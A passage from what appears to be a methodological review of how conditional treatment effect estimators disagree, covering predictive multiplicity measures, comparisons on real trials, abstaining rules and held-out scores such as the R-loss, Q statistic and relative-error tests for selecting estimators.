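The other measures depend on a cutoff too. P's top 20% are persons 1 and 2, and Q's are persons 3 and 1, so they have one of the two people in common. Their top 30% are the same three people. The share of people whose estimates differ by more than ε is 70% for ε = 1, 50% for ε = 3 and 10% for ε = 5. An analyst can get very different answers by choosing ε afterwards, so it is sensible to fix it in advance at the smallest difference that would matter to a patient.

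The table is an unfavourable case, because many predictions are near zero and P's average is higher than Q's. If both sets of predictions are bell-shaped and centred on zero, the share of people whose two predictions have opposite signs is arccos(r)/π. That is 10% at a correlation of 0.95, 23% at 0.74 and 39% at 0.35. If most effects are far from zero, even poorly correlated estimators will lead to the same treatment for nearly everyone. To judge how much disagreement affects decisions, the reader needs to know where the predictions lie relative to the cutoff as well as how correlated they are.

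### Predictive multiplicity

Ordinary prediction models have the same problem, and the literature on it has its own measures. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as conflicting predictions from models that perform almost equally well. The method starts with a baseline model and collects every model whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of the baseline's. This collection is often called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

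Marx and colleagues define two measures over this set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

The smallest example in "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" has 100 data points in four blocks of 25. Four straight-line classifiers tie for the best possible accuracy, 75 points right, and each misclassifies a different block. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Every point gets conflicting predictions from some pair, so ambiguity is 100%. On COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for more than 17% of people, and ambiguity was 44%.

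They also prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. When two yes-or-no predictions conflict, one of them must be wrong, so the conflicts can't outnumber the two models' errors combined. The same reasoning gives the bound D ≤ r₁ + r₂ for two effect estimators. In the four-block example, the bound is 2 × 25% = 50%, which the classifiers reach.

An estimated effect is a number, so the definitions need adapting. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapted them for predicted risks by counting a conflict only when a person's risk changes by at least a set threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses averages instead. It defines ambiguity as the gap between the highest and lowest prediction for each person, averaged over people, and discrepancy as the largest average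 gap between any two models. With only P and Q in the set, both equal 3.0 points.

Ambiguity and discrepancy both depend on how many models the analyst tried. Adding a model can raise either measure but never lower it, as Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) note in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers. An ambiguity computed from 22 estimators is therefore not comparable with one computed from four.

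The harder problem with effects is deciding which estimators belong in the set. Classifiers can be chosen by their error on held-out data, but effect error can't be measured on real patients, and outcome error is too loose a substitute. In the earlier example with two groups, a 1% tolerance on outcome error would admit both estimators, although they disagree about which group benefits.

Under Ganesh and colleagues' broader definition, two models belong to the same set if they are close on every performance measure the analyst cares about. An analyst could include a proxy loss among these measures, but would still have to choose a tolerance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), which audits ordinary classifiers, leaves that choice to each application.

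When two estimators disagree about a treatment's effect on a patient, only the average over many similar patients can show which was closer. The patient's own later outcome doesn't resolve the disagreement, as a defendant's later behavior does when two models disagree about whether he will reoffend.

Behzad and colleagues applied the idea to CATE estimators on two data sets, Twins and National Study. They used a causal tree to divide people into 468 and 173 subgroups, respectively, then trained S-, T-, X- and R-learners and an uplift tree (a decision tree built to find differences in effect). They searched for pairs with comparable accuracy whose estimates differed by more than 0.04 in at least 1% of the subgroups, and found some on both data sets. Because they searched for disagreement, their results don't show how common it is. Their standard for comparable accuracy was also loose. It allowed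 mean squared errors to differ by up to 0.05, so an estimator with a typical error of 0.22 could count as comparable to a perfect one.

### A job marketplace and a trial in Ghana

Two studies from 2026 compared estimators on real experiments and found very different levels of agreement. Wu and Yan (2026), in *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments*, used an experiment in LinkedIn's job marketplace that changed how much free service a job posting receives before the employer has to pay to promote it. Clusters of postings were randomised to the old level or a new one. Wu and Yan estimated the effect on paid conversions, which are rare, and on job seekers' engagement, which gives a much denser signal. They trained an X-learner, an R-learner and a causal forest on the same data and computed Spearman correlations between the three models' estimates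 on held-out postings.

| Pair | Paid conversions | Job seekers' engagement |
|---|---|---|
| X-learner and R-learner | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| X-learner and causal forest | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| R-learner and causal forest | 0.36 | 0.76 |

All three estimators have the same target, so Wu and Yan attribute the differences to noise from a finite sample. They suggest that rare outcomes hurt the causal forest most because it estimates effects within small neighbourhoods of similar postings. Suppose 1% of postings lead to a conversion and a neighbourhood contains 100 treated and 100 untreated postings. One extra conversion among the treated postings raises the estimated effect by one percentage point, as much as the conversion rate itself. Engagement varies across many more postings, so a single posting affects the estimate less. The X- and R-learners fit models to all the data at once, which makes their estimates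 more stable when conversions are rare.

This explanation fits the figures, though Wu and Yan ran no experiment to isolate it. Their causal forest, like the R-learner, removes the predictable part of the outcome and of the treatment before estimating effects. Their estimates correlate at only 0.36 on conversions, so sharing an objective was evidently not enough to make the two methods agree. Wu and Yan tested predictions against observed effects only for the X-learner, so the comparison doesn't establish that the three estimators were equally accurate.

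Noise in the estimates lowers the correlation between estimators. Suppose each estimate is the true effect plus an independent error of the same typical size. The correlation between two estimators is then the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.80 when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.34 when they have a standard deviation of 1.4. The correlation is lower when outcomes are rare, because the errors are larger, and when a treatment affects everyone almost equally, because the true effects vary less.

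Estimators from the same family tend to be wrong about the same people in the same direction, because they smooth over the same people and shrink toward the same defaults. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Li, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a reanalysis of a trial in Ghana. The trial randomised 32 community health centres to offer patients either health insurance alone or insurance plus a nurse-led programme for controlling blood pressure. Of the 757 patients, 641 had a usable outcome after 12 months.

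Li and colleagues estimated each patient's effect on diastolic blood pressure with four methods based on Bayesian trees. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between every pair of methods exceeded 0.95. Small decision trees summarising each method's estimates all had the same structure. In the main analysis, women benefited more than men, women with some schooling benefited most, and among men, non-smokers benefited more than smokers.

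Three of the four methods are versions of BART that include the treatment as an ordinary input and adjust for each health centre. They differ mainly in how the software fits the model, and their estimates correlate at about 0.99. The fourth, a Bayesian causal forest, models the effect separately, and its estimates correlate slightly less with those of the other three. All four used 200 trees for each component and the same 13 characteristics. The S- and T-learners that agreed closely on Künzel and colleagues' voting data also shared a base learner.

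Li and colleagues compared ten methods in simulations, including a causal forest, gradient boosting and a smooth additive model. In the most complex setting, the four Bayesian tree methods had clearly lower errors in their effect estimates than the other six. The analysis of the Ghana trial includes only those four, so it compares the methods least likely to disagree.

Two methods whose estimates have a correlation above 0.95 can still give some patients opposite recommendations. In Ghana, the estimated average effect was a fall of 1.0 mmHg (95% credible interval from a fall of 3.5 to a rise of 1.4). Individual estimates ranged from clear reductions to clear increases, and many of their intervals included zero. Patients with estimates near zero could get opposite signs from the two methods.

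### Treatment rules from 22 methods

*Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2023) compared methods by the treatment recommendations a doctor would need, rather than by correlations between their predictions. The study applied 22 methods to two randomised trials, fitting each method on two-thirds of the data and testing it on the rest. The methods included a causal forest, the five metalearners with logistic regression and with random forests, and outcome weighted learning and contrast weighted learning, which search directly for a good rule without estimating effects.

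The first was the International Stroke Trial, one of the two aspirin trials that Chen and colleagues used. A good outcome meant being alive and independent after six months. For each rule, Bouvier and colleagues estimated the share of test patients who would have a good outcome if doctors followed it.

| Rule | Share given aspirin | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast weighted learning | 11.4% | 40.0% |
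| T-learner, random forests | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Outcome weighted learning | 89.8% | 39.9% |
| Causal forest | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Aspirin for nobody | 0% | 38.0% |
| Aspirin for everybody | 100% | 39.6% |

The percentage of good outcomes under each rule has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the test data can't show which rule gives better outcomes. Outcome weighted learning and contrast weighted learning disagree on at least 78% of patients, because the shares they treat differ by 78 percentage points. Even if the rule that treats fewer patients treated only patients whom the other also treats, kappa would be at most 0.03.

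Methods agreed more with others in their own family. Among the metalearners with logistic regression, kappa ranged from 0.77 to 1. The random forest metalearners agreed moderately to highly with one another and less with the logistic ones. Most pairs of methods from different families showed almost no correlation in whom they would treat. The treatment rules also relied on different patient characteristics. Virtual twins, which fits a decision tree to effects predicted by a random forest, recommended against aspirin for drowsy patients, while outcome weighted learning recommended against it for unconscious ones. The random forest metalearners recommended aspirin for patients in South America but not for those in the Middle East or South Asia.

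Some methods agree perfectly for mathematical reasons. A-learning and the modified covariate method gave identical recommendations because, in a trial with equal chances of treatment, they minimise the same quantity up to a change of scale. Counting them as independent evidence would exaggerate the support for their rule. The S- and T-learners with logistic regression treated the same 56.7% of patients. If the S-learner's model lets treatment interact with every characteristic, it is equivalent to the T-learner's two separate regressions.

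The trial probably explains much of the disagreement between families. A statistical test found no significant variation in aspirin's effect, and letting the effect vary between patients accounted for only 0.7% of the model's predictive information. Among the test patients, most rules did no better than treating the same share of patients at random. As explained above, noise makes estimators correlate poorly when the true effect varies little, unless they share errors. These low kappas therefore show how the methods behave when effects barely vary, and agreement could be higher for a treatment with large, well-measured differences in effect.

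The second trial, CRASH-3, tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with head injuries. The methods used only six patient characteristics, and again agreed mainly with others in the same family. A-learning and the modified covariate method separated patients who benefited from those who didn't much better than the other methods did, so their disagreement with those methods was between better and worse rules. These two methods mostly recommended the drug for patients with moderate coma scores and reactive pupils.

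In CRASH-3, contrast weighted learning recommended the drug for no patients and outcome weighted learning recommended it for all of them. Kappa can't rise above zero when one rule treats all patients or none, so Bouvier and colleagues reported no kappa for such pairs, including this one, even though the two rules disagreed about every patient.

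## The view that disagreement is a reason to withhold judgement

In their 2018 paper, Künzel and colleagues ran 28 estimators on the learning-mindset data. They advise analysts to fit many estimators, act on the estimated effect for a person where the estimators agree, and reserve judgement where some predict benefit and others harm.

The argument starts from the difficulty of choosing one estimator. Held-out data can't settle the choice as they would in ordinary prediction, because nobody can measure the error in an estimated effect for a real person. The theorems that favour one estimator over another rest on assumptions that analysts often can't verify. Analysts then choose by habit, and an analyst with a stake in the result can pick the estimator that gives the result they want. But if all 28 estimators predict that a student will benefit, the recommendation to treat her doesn't depend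 on who ran the analysis.

Comparing estimators can also reveal errors that one estimator's confidence interval misses. In simulations from Künzel's earlier metalearner paper, bootstrap intervals (which come from refitting an estimator to resampled data) were narrower where overlap was missing, although the estimates there were worse. When two estimators of the same CATE differ, at least one of them must be wrong, but estimators that agree may share an error.

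Even the estimator that is most accurate overall may do badly for some kinds of people, and a spread of estimates can show which kinds. Künzel and colleagues also mention a stricter option, using the most pessimistic estimate for each person. In the earlier table of ten patients, that rule would give the drug only to the three patients whom both P and Q would treat. Reserving judgement would leave four patients undecided.

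### The 28 estimators and the subgroups they suggested

The data came from a trial in 76 American high schools, and the workshop organisers altered the records so that students with better prospects were more likely to have done the exercises. Of the 14 procedures, each run with and without the school identifier, eight paired the S-, T- or X-learner, or a version of the DR-learner, with either random forests or BART. Three were S-, T- and X-learners built on neural networks, two were R-learners, and one was a causal forest.

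The four methods' 95% confidence intervals for the average effect lay between 0.22 and 0.28, and all included the true value of 0.24. The 28 estimates for individual students were much less consistent, and they varied widely for five of the ten students shown.

Künzel and colleagues leave those five cases unsettled and use the estimators to look for groups of students with unusual effects. They split the data into an exploration half and a validation half, keeping students from the same school in the same half. They trained every estimator on the exploration half, plotted the estimates against each characteristic, and wrote down hypotheses. They then estimated the average effect in each proposed group from the validation half. A pattern that was only noise in the exploration half would usually fail this test, because the validation half came from schools that weren't used to train the estimators.

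The organisers later published the formula behind the data in *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies*, so the findings can be compared with the truth.

| Characteristic | Average effects in the validation half | Result | Role in the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mindset norms (how far students see intelligence as fixed) | 0.31 below a cutoff, 0.21 above it | survived (p = 0.003) | adds 0.05 where the measure is low |
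| School achievement | 0.19 low, 0.28 middle, 0.24 high | no significant differences | subtracts 0.05 in the lowest-achieving schools |
| Urbanicity | 0.16 in one category, 0.28 in the others | survived (p = 0.008) | none directly |
| Student's own expectation of success | one level against the rest | failed (p = 0.56) | none |

The validation step rejected a false pattern and confirmed a true one, though it estimated the difference at 0.10, twice the 0.05 in the formula. It missed the effect of school achievement because the interval for the lowest-achieving schools, 0.10 to 0.32, was too wide. The largest difference in the formula, a reduction of 0.08 for three categories of race or ethnicity, was not among the hypotheses tested.

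Urbanicity is a harder case. The effect was smaller in the category Künzel and colleagues identified, but only because those schools tended to have strong fixed-mindset norms and low achievement. The test was also less independent than the others, because the team looked at urbanicity after other workshop teams had reported it, and those teams had access to the whole data set, including the validation students.

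The paper recommends the exercises for every student because it found no group with a significant negative effect, though it warns that an unmeasured confounder could undermine this advice. The part of the true effect that depended on recorded characteristics ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, so the advice was sound for nearly everyone, and it didn't require an answer about the five disputed students. In effect, the paper relied on the average effect where individual effects were uncertain. A doctor who withholds judgement about aspirin also needs some basis for deciding what to do, since not prescribing it is a decision too.

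### What the 28 estimates do and don't establish

Weak overlap, which Künzel and colleagues suggested as the cause of the spread, already looked doubtful from their own estimates, and the organisers describe overlap in the final data as "quite good". Judging by the formula, a likelier cause is that effects vary between schools and each school has too few students to estimate its own effect precisely. The organisers gave each school its own random addition to the effect, with a standard deviation of 0.105, which no recorded characteristic explains. An average school has about 130 students, of whom about 43 did the exercises, and outcomes vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even after perfect adjustment for confounding, comparing the two groups within one school would estimate its effect with a standard error of about 0.09. That is nearly as large as the real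 differences between schools, so an estimator that relies on a school's own data and one that pulls each school toward the average can give quite different answers for the same student.

An estimator that includes the school identifier can estimate the effect in a student's own school, while one without it estimates the average effect in schools with similar features. Any disagreement that comes from this difference is no reason to doubt either estimator.

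The study also does not show that equally accurate estimators disagree. Künzel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 28 estimators may generalise better than others, and argue only that a reasonable analyst could have chosen any of them. If a few were much worse than the rest, they might account for the wide spread of estimates for five students. The organisers had the true effects and could have measured how far each estimator's estimates were from them, but the study does not report these errors.

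The advice to withhold judgement depends on which estimators the analyst includes. The paper says that a decision is safe if most estimators agree, but that analysts should reserve judgement if some predict a positive response and some a negative one. These conditions conflict for a student with 27 positive estimates and one negative, who meets both.

Requiring unanimity makes the rule very cautious. Suppose a treatment helps a patient, and the benefit is twice the typical error of any one estimator. With normally distributed errors, one estimator gets the sign right about 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, five estimators all get it right 89% of the time, and 28 all get it right just over half the time. Real estimators share some of their errors, so the decline would be slower. Even so, adding one method whose sign is no better than a coin flip removes half of the cases on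 which the others agreed.

A majority rule is less sensitive to one bad method, but it depends on the mix of methods. Eleven of the 14 procedures use decision trees, so the tree-based methods would decide most cases. Averaging the estimates would also dilute a bad method, but it would hide the conflict. Whichever rule analysts use, fixing the list of estimators in advance would stop them from choosing a list that produces the doubt or confidence they want, though the list could still be a poor one.

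### Listing every grouping that fits well

*Robustly Estimating Heterogeneity in Factorial Data Using Rashomon Partitions* (Venkateswaran, Sankar and colleagues, 2024) uses an explicit test, rather than a list chosen by the analyst, to decide which models to consider. It covers data in which each characteristic has a few levels. For example, two drugs at three doses each and three weight classes make 27 combinations. A partition sorts the combinations into pools and assumes that everyone in a pool has the same expected outcome. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pool 27 combinations, and many may fit the data almost equally well while implying different treatment effects.

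The method first rules out partitions that make little scientific sense, such as one that pools a low dose with a high dose but not with the dose between them. It scores the rest by how well they fit the outcomes, with a penalty for each extra pool, and keeps every partition whose score passes a threshold. The algorithm can find all of these without scoring every partition, because it discards any partition containing pools that fit so badly that even a perfect fit elsewhere couldn't reach the threshold. The analyst then counts how many of the remaining partitions support a conclusion.

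Venkateswaran and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which 50,083 past donors to an American political charity received letters, some of them offering to match donations. The original analysis found that matching worked only in states that had voted Republican in 2004, and that the size of the match made no difference. Fewer than 1% of the near-optimal partitions did not distinguish between Republican and Democratic states, which supports the first finding. The second is less well supported, because matches more generous than one-to-one had a different effect from one-to-one matches in all the partitions for Democratic states and in 65% of those for Republican states. The direction of the difference varied with other features of the offer, such as the maximum total match.

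They also reanalysed a trial in Hyderabad, India, which randomly assigned 102 neighbourhoods to get a microcredit lender or not. For most of the 16 household profiles they examined, the partitions supported no stable conclusion. The clearest exception was large households without a previous business, in areas with little debt and few businesses. These households borrowed more, consumed more and worked less when the lender arrived. The partitions consistently showed no effect of microcredit on profits in any profile, but the method's penalty may have contributed to this, because merging treated and untreated households into one pool reduces the number of pools and sets their estimated effect to zero.

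The partitions are chosen by a clearer standard than the 28 estimators, and the set includes every near-optimal partition in the class. The analyst still chooses the threshold, the penalty and how to divide continuous characteristics into levels. Partitions are also judged by how well they fit outcomes, which is a weak test of their effect estimates. This mostly makes the method more cautious, because a weak test admits more partitions and a conclusion has to hold across all of them.

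The threshold can nevertheless create false confidence. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (Fan, Pan and McCormick, 2026) shows this with survey data on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. McCormick also worked on the original method. The data compare groups of people and involve no treatment. The near-optimal partitions, 2,435 of them in the new analysis, had suggested that Black men have longer telomeres than Black women and that telomeres lengthen with age among White people. Both patterns contradict earlier research.

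Fan and colleagues used the same partitions as a starting point for a search over all permitted partitions, weighting each by its probability given the data. This search showed that the two surprising patterns were probably artefacts of the cutoff. Partitions below a cutoff may each be improbable, but there can be so many that together they outweigh those above it. The cutoff did much less harm on the charity data, where the average error relative to a long benchmark run was 0.05, compared with 0.73 on the telomere data.

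### Models that abstain

An abstaining ensemble is a group of models that makes a prediction only when its members agree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues tested the idea on medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They trained 1,500 neural networks, in sets of 50, on five kinds of image, including X-rays, CT scans and breast ultrasounds. The networks in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Even so, for half of the breast ultrasounds, at least one of the 50 networks of one type gave a different diagnosis from the others. Networks of another type disagreed on only 1.2% of blood cell images.

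Ensembles of two, five or ten networks that abstained unless unanimous were generally more consistent than single networks, and more often right when they made a prediction. On CT scans, for example, two single networks of one type agreed on 95.9% of images, while two ensembles of ten agreed on 97.5% of the images for which both gave an answer. However, more images got no answer. On breast ultrasounds, where the test set had only 156 images, agreement fell slightly for two of the four network types. All the networks misdiagnosed some of the same X-rays, and abstaining when networks disagree can't catch those errors.

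These results are for classification, where each image has a recorded diagnosis, so Lockfisch and colleagues could check that the unanimous predictions were more accurate. Nobody can check a patient's treatment effect this way, so tests of abstention in effect estimation have relied on data with known or simulated effects.

Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, ran such tests on the IHDP and ACIC benchmarks. They fitted neural networks to outcomes, then made many versions of each network by randomly switching off some of its units. If the variance of the versions' effect estimates for a patient exceeded a threshold, the system made no recommendation. This worked better than excluding patients whose propensity score was close to 0 or 1. The propensity score shows how treatment was divided among similar patients,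 but not how many similar patients there were, so a rare type of patient can have a score of 0.5 even when there is almost no data on them. This may also be why good overlap didn't prevent disagreement about the five students.

Versions of one network share its structure and defaults, so the spread of their estimates can miss the disagreement between different methods. Uncertainty can also be measured without comparing models. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), which deferred uncertain treatment recommendations to an expert, a single model did better than an ensemble of five networks.

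Another rule, in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025), is to defer to an expert when the uncertainty interval for a patient's effect includes zero, or when overlap is lacking. The first condition treats wide and narrow intervals alike. If the interval runs from −10 to +12 points, the treatment could cause a large harm or a large benefit. The choice hardly matters when the interval runs from −0.2 to +0.2 points, and the expert's time would be better spent on another patient.

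In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) assume that abstaining, which leaves a case to someone else, gives the expected outcome of a coin flip between treating and not treating, plus a fixed bonus. Suppose the bonus is 1 point on a recovery scale. If a drug would raise a patient's expected recovery from 58 to 62, the coin flip gives 60 and abstaining gives 61, so the drug is better. If the drug would raise it only from 60 to 61, abstaining gives 61.5 and is better. In general, abstaining is better when the effect, whether positive or negative, is smaller in size than twice the bonus.

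The method does not need an estimate of the CATE. It uses half of the data to find the treatment rule with the best estimated outcomes within a chosen class, such as small decision trees. It then collects all the rules that do nearly as well and modifies each to abstain wherever it conflicts with the best one. It uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified rules. The method collects rules based on the estimated outcomes of following them, which is closer to what a doctor cares about than how well a model fits past outcomes.

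Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when the treatment probabilities are known, the shortfall from the best rule in the class shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of records. Without the bonus, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√n. With a hundred times as many patients, the first bound falls by a factor of nearly 100 and the second by about 10. The faster rate requires the bonus to reflect a real advantage, so a hospital would need a specialist who does better than a coin flip on the deferred cases. The guarantee weakens as that advantage shrinks.

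In simulations on synthetic data, abstentions were replaced with an existing treatment policy, and the new rule was adopted only if a test on separate data showed an improvement. Across more than 2,000 runs, the rate of wrongly adopting a worse policy stayed at or below 5%. With 500 records or fewer, choosing the best rule without abstention worked better, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improved outcomes more often and by more. How to run the method efficiently with decision trees remains an open problem.

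## The view that held-out data can pick the best estimator

Künzel and colleagues withhold judgement partly because they see no reliable way to choose among reasonable estimators. Other researchers think analysts can use held-out data to choose. If one estimator has an effect error of 1 and another has an effect error of 4, their disagreement about a patient is no reason for doubt, because the analyst should use the more accurate one. To identify it, the analyst needs a score that can be computed from real data and that ranks estimators in the same order as effect error.

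Schuler and colleagues made an early case for this view in 2018. They used 16 simulated data sets with known true effects to test how well different scores chose among candidate estimators. According to Curth and van der Schaar, the R-learner's objective did best overall. But a 2022 benchmark by Mahajan and colleagues found that no score beat the others on every data set and that the R-learner's objective did not stand out.

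### Four scores

Each score uses held-out records, which the analyst kept back when fitting the candidates. For the plug-in loss, the analyst fits a new effect estimator τ̃ to these records and treats its predictions as the true effects:

plug-in loss = (1/n) Σ (τ̃(xᵢ) − τ̂(xᵢ))²

This loss is D², the squared disagreement between the candidate and the reference estimator τ̃. Errors that the candidate shares with the reference reduce D, so the loss favours candidates with similar errors. The method is also circular, since an analyst with a very accurate reference estimator could use that estimator directly.

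The R-loss is the R-learner's objective without the penalty:

R-loss = (1/n) Σ [(Yᵢ − m̃(xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − ẽ(xᵢ))·τ̂(xᵢ)]²

The analyst fits m̃ and ẽ to the held-out records and uses them to compute the R-loss for every candidate. If both are right, the expected R-loss is the noise variance plus the average of e(1 − e)(τ̂ − τ)². Outcome error has the same form but uses each candidate's own m̂, so a poor m̂ raises that candidate's error.

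The factor e(1 − e) can still make the R-loss pick the wrong estimator. Suppose half of a population has a 50% chance of treatment and the other half has a 5% chance. One candidate misses the effect by 2 in the first half and is right in the second, so its mean squared error is 2. Another is right in the first half and misses by 4 in the second, so its mean squared error is 8. These errors add 0.5 and 0.38 to the R-loss, respectively, so the R-loss picks the second candidate even though its mean squared error is four times as large.

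The doubly robust loss compares each prediction with the DR-learner's score for that person, here written Γᵢ:

doubly robust loss = (1/n) Σ (Γᵢ − τ̂(xᵢ))²

If either the propensity model or the outcome models are correct, the expected loss is the squared error in the estimated effect plus the variance of Γ around τ, and that variance is the same for every candidate. This loss weights everyone equally, but small propensities make Γ very noisy.

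The Q statistic of Yu and Sun comes from multiplying out the squared effect error:

E[(τ̂ − τ)²] = E[τ²] + E[τ̂²] − 2E[ττ̂]

Nobody can measure E[τ²] directly, but it doesn't depend on the candidate. Dropping it leaves

Q = E[τ̂²] − 2E[ττ̂]

which ranks estimators exactly as effect error does. The term E[ττ̂] still contains the unknown τ. In a trial with an even chance of treatment, an analyst can replace τ with twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. If people of some type average 61 with treatment and 59 without it, half of them contribute 122 on average and the other half −118, and the mean is 2, the true effect. This makes the estimate of Q unbiased without any outcome model. For other known treatment probabilities, the analyst divides the outcome by the probability of the treatment the person received.

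The table below gives the expected scores for the earlier example with groups A and B when the nuisance models are right. The chance of treatment is still even, and the standard deviation is still 10. The reference estimator for the plug-in loss predicts 3 in A and 1 in B.

| Prediction | Effect in A | Effect in B | Squared effect error | Plug-in loss | R-loss | Doubly robust loss | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
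| Truth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 400 | −4 |
| Estimator 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 101 | 404 | 0 |
| Estimator 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 101 | 404 | 0 |
| No effect for anyone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 101 | 404 | 0 |

The R-loss, the doubly robust loss and Q all rank the truth first and tie the other three predictions. The plug-in loss ties estimator 1 with the truth, because its reference has a milder version of estimator 1's error. The plug-in loss also ranks estimator 2 last, although estimators 1 and 2 are equally accurate.

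Predicting no effect for anyone gives a Q of zero, so an estimator with a positive Q has a larger effect error than that prediction. Estimators 1 and 2 only match its error.

The stand-in values for τ are unbiased but noisy. With outcomes around 60, they are around 120 or −120, and their standard deviation is about 122. With 2,000 held-out people, the estimated gap in Q between estimator 1 and the truth would have a standard error of about 11, though the gap is only 4. Yu and Sun reduce this noise by adding a correction that is based on predicted outcomes and averages zero. They show that the doubly robust loss is Q with one such correction, plus a constant. In a trial with an even chance of treatment, the R-loss is a quarter of a corrected Q, plus a constant. The three scores should therefore rank the same estimator best in a large enough trial of that kind.

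Outside randomised trials, every score depends on the same assumptions as the estimators. If an unrecorded characteristic influences who gets treated, the held-out records contain the same distortion as the training records. The estimator that reproduces this distortion most closely will then get the best score.

### Testing whether one estimator beats another

A score ranks two candidates even when the gap between them is only noise. Gao (2024), in *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator via analysis of relative error*, proposes a confidence interval for the gap. The relative error of two estimators is the difference between their squared effect errors:

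δ = E[τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)τ]

To estimate estimator 1's Q minus estimator 2's, the analyst replaces τ with each held-out person's doubly robust score Γ, averages the results over people, and uses the spread of the individual results to calculate an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, estimator 2 is more accurate, and if it is all below zero, estimator 1 is. An interval that contains zero doesn't show which is more accurate, or that they are equally accurate.

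Estimating the gap is easier than estimating each error separately. The squared effect error contains τ², and mistakes in the nuisance models can badly distort the estimate of that term. In one of Gao's examples, the estimated squared errors were negative, even though a squared error cannot be negative. The τ² terms cancel in the gap. In a randomised trial, the analyst knows the treatment probabilities, so the estimated gap is unbiased even if the outcome models are wrong.

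Gao tested the method by training two T-learners, one using the lasso and the other boosted trees, on 2,802 records from the ACIC2016 benchmark and comparing them on the remaining 2,000. The 90% intervals for the difference between their errors were reliable even with deliberately poor nuisance models, while the intervals for each estimator's own error then almost never contained the true value. The relative-error test also picked the better estimator more often than the four alternatives. In half of the scenarios, though, the boosted trees were far more accurate than the lasso, which makes the better estimator easier to identify than when the two are similarly accurate.

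In the invented population, the analyst would need about 3,100 held-out people for a 95% interval for the relative error to exclude zero 80% of the time, even though the comparison is between a perfect estimator and one that is no better than predicting no effect. With correct nuisance models, Γ has a standard deviation of 20 around the true effect. Estimator 1's predictions differ from the truth by 2 for everyone, so each person's term in the relative error has a standard deviation of 2 × 2 × 20 = 80. The expected gap is 4. With 2,000 held-out people, the standard error is 80/√2,000, or about 1.8, and the interval would exclude zero only about 61% of the time.

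The gap reaches two standard errors at 1,600 people, the same number as for outcome error in the earlier calculation, which assumed that both candidates had the right m. In that case, the relative-error test gets no more information from the data than a comparison of outcome errors does, but it also works for candidates with poor outcome predictions or none.

Estimators 1 and 2 tie on this test, as they did on outcome error. The interval for the gap between them would be wider, because its width is proportional to D. With 2,000 people, the standard error is about 3.6. A 95% interval would still exclude zero about 5% of the time, and the analyst would then conclude by chance that one estimator is better.

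Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause almost the same problem. Suppose two estimators have effect errors of 2.0 and 2.1 and their errors are unrelated. Their disagreement D is 2.9, larger than either error, but the gap in squared error is only 0.41. With the same noise as before, the gap reaches two standard errors at about 320,000 held-out people, and few medical trials have close to that many patients.

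Even a clear winner may be the wrong choice for a particular patient. If one estimator is off by 0.5 for 95% of people and by 4 for the other 5%, its mean squared error is about 1.0. Another that is off by 1.5 for everyone has a higher mean squared error, 2.25, but is much more accurate for the 5%. Gao recommends extending the test to subgroups for this reason, though the test would be less able to find a winner in small subgroups because they have less data.

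*A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to observational data. The original interval needs both the propensity model and the outcome models to approach the truth as data accumulate. The outcome model for treated people also has to make predictions for untreated people, who may be very different. Guo and colleagues fit the outcome models with weights based on the propensity and on the gap between the two candidate estimators' predictions. Their interval remains valid when the outcome models are wrong, as long as the propensity model is right. This helps less in trials, where treatment probabilities are known in advance.

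A pairwise test compares only two estimators, but a researcher may have 20 candidates. Guo and Gao (2026), in *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, return a set of estimators that contains the most accurate candidate with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They test each candidate against its rivals and remove it if there is strong evidence that a rival is more accurate. A simpler version uses only the rival with the largest lead, but then adding poor candidates to the list raises the threshold for removing any candidate. Guo and Gao instead average the gaps in estimated accuracy over all rivals, with much larger weights on the rivals that seem to be ahead. They fit the nuisance models on one half of the held-out data and compute the gaps on the other, then swap the halves. The weights come from a further split within each half. In their experiments, a less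 careful split removed the best candidate too often.

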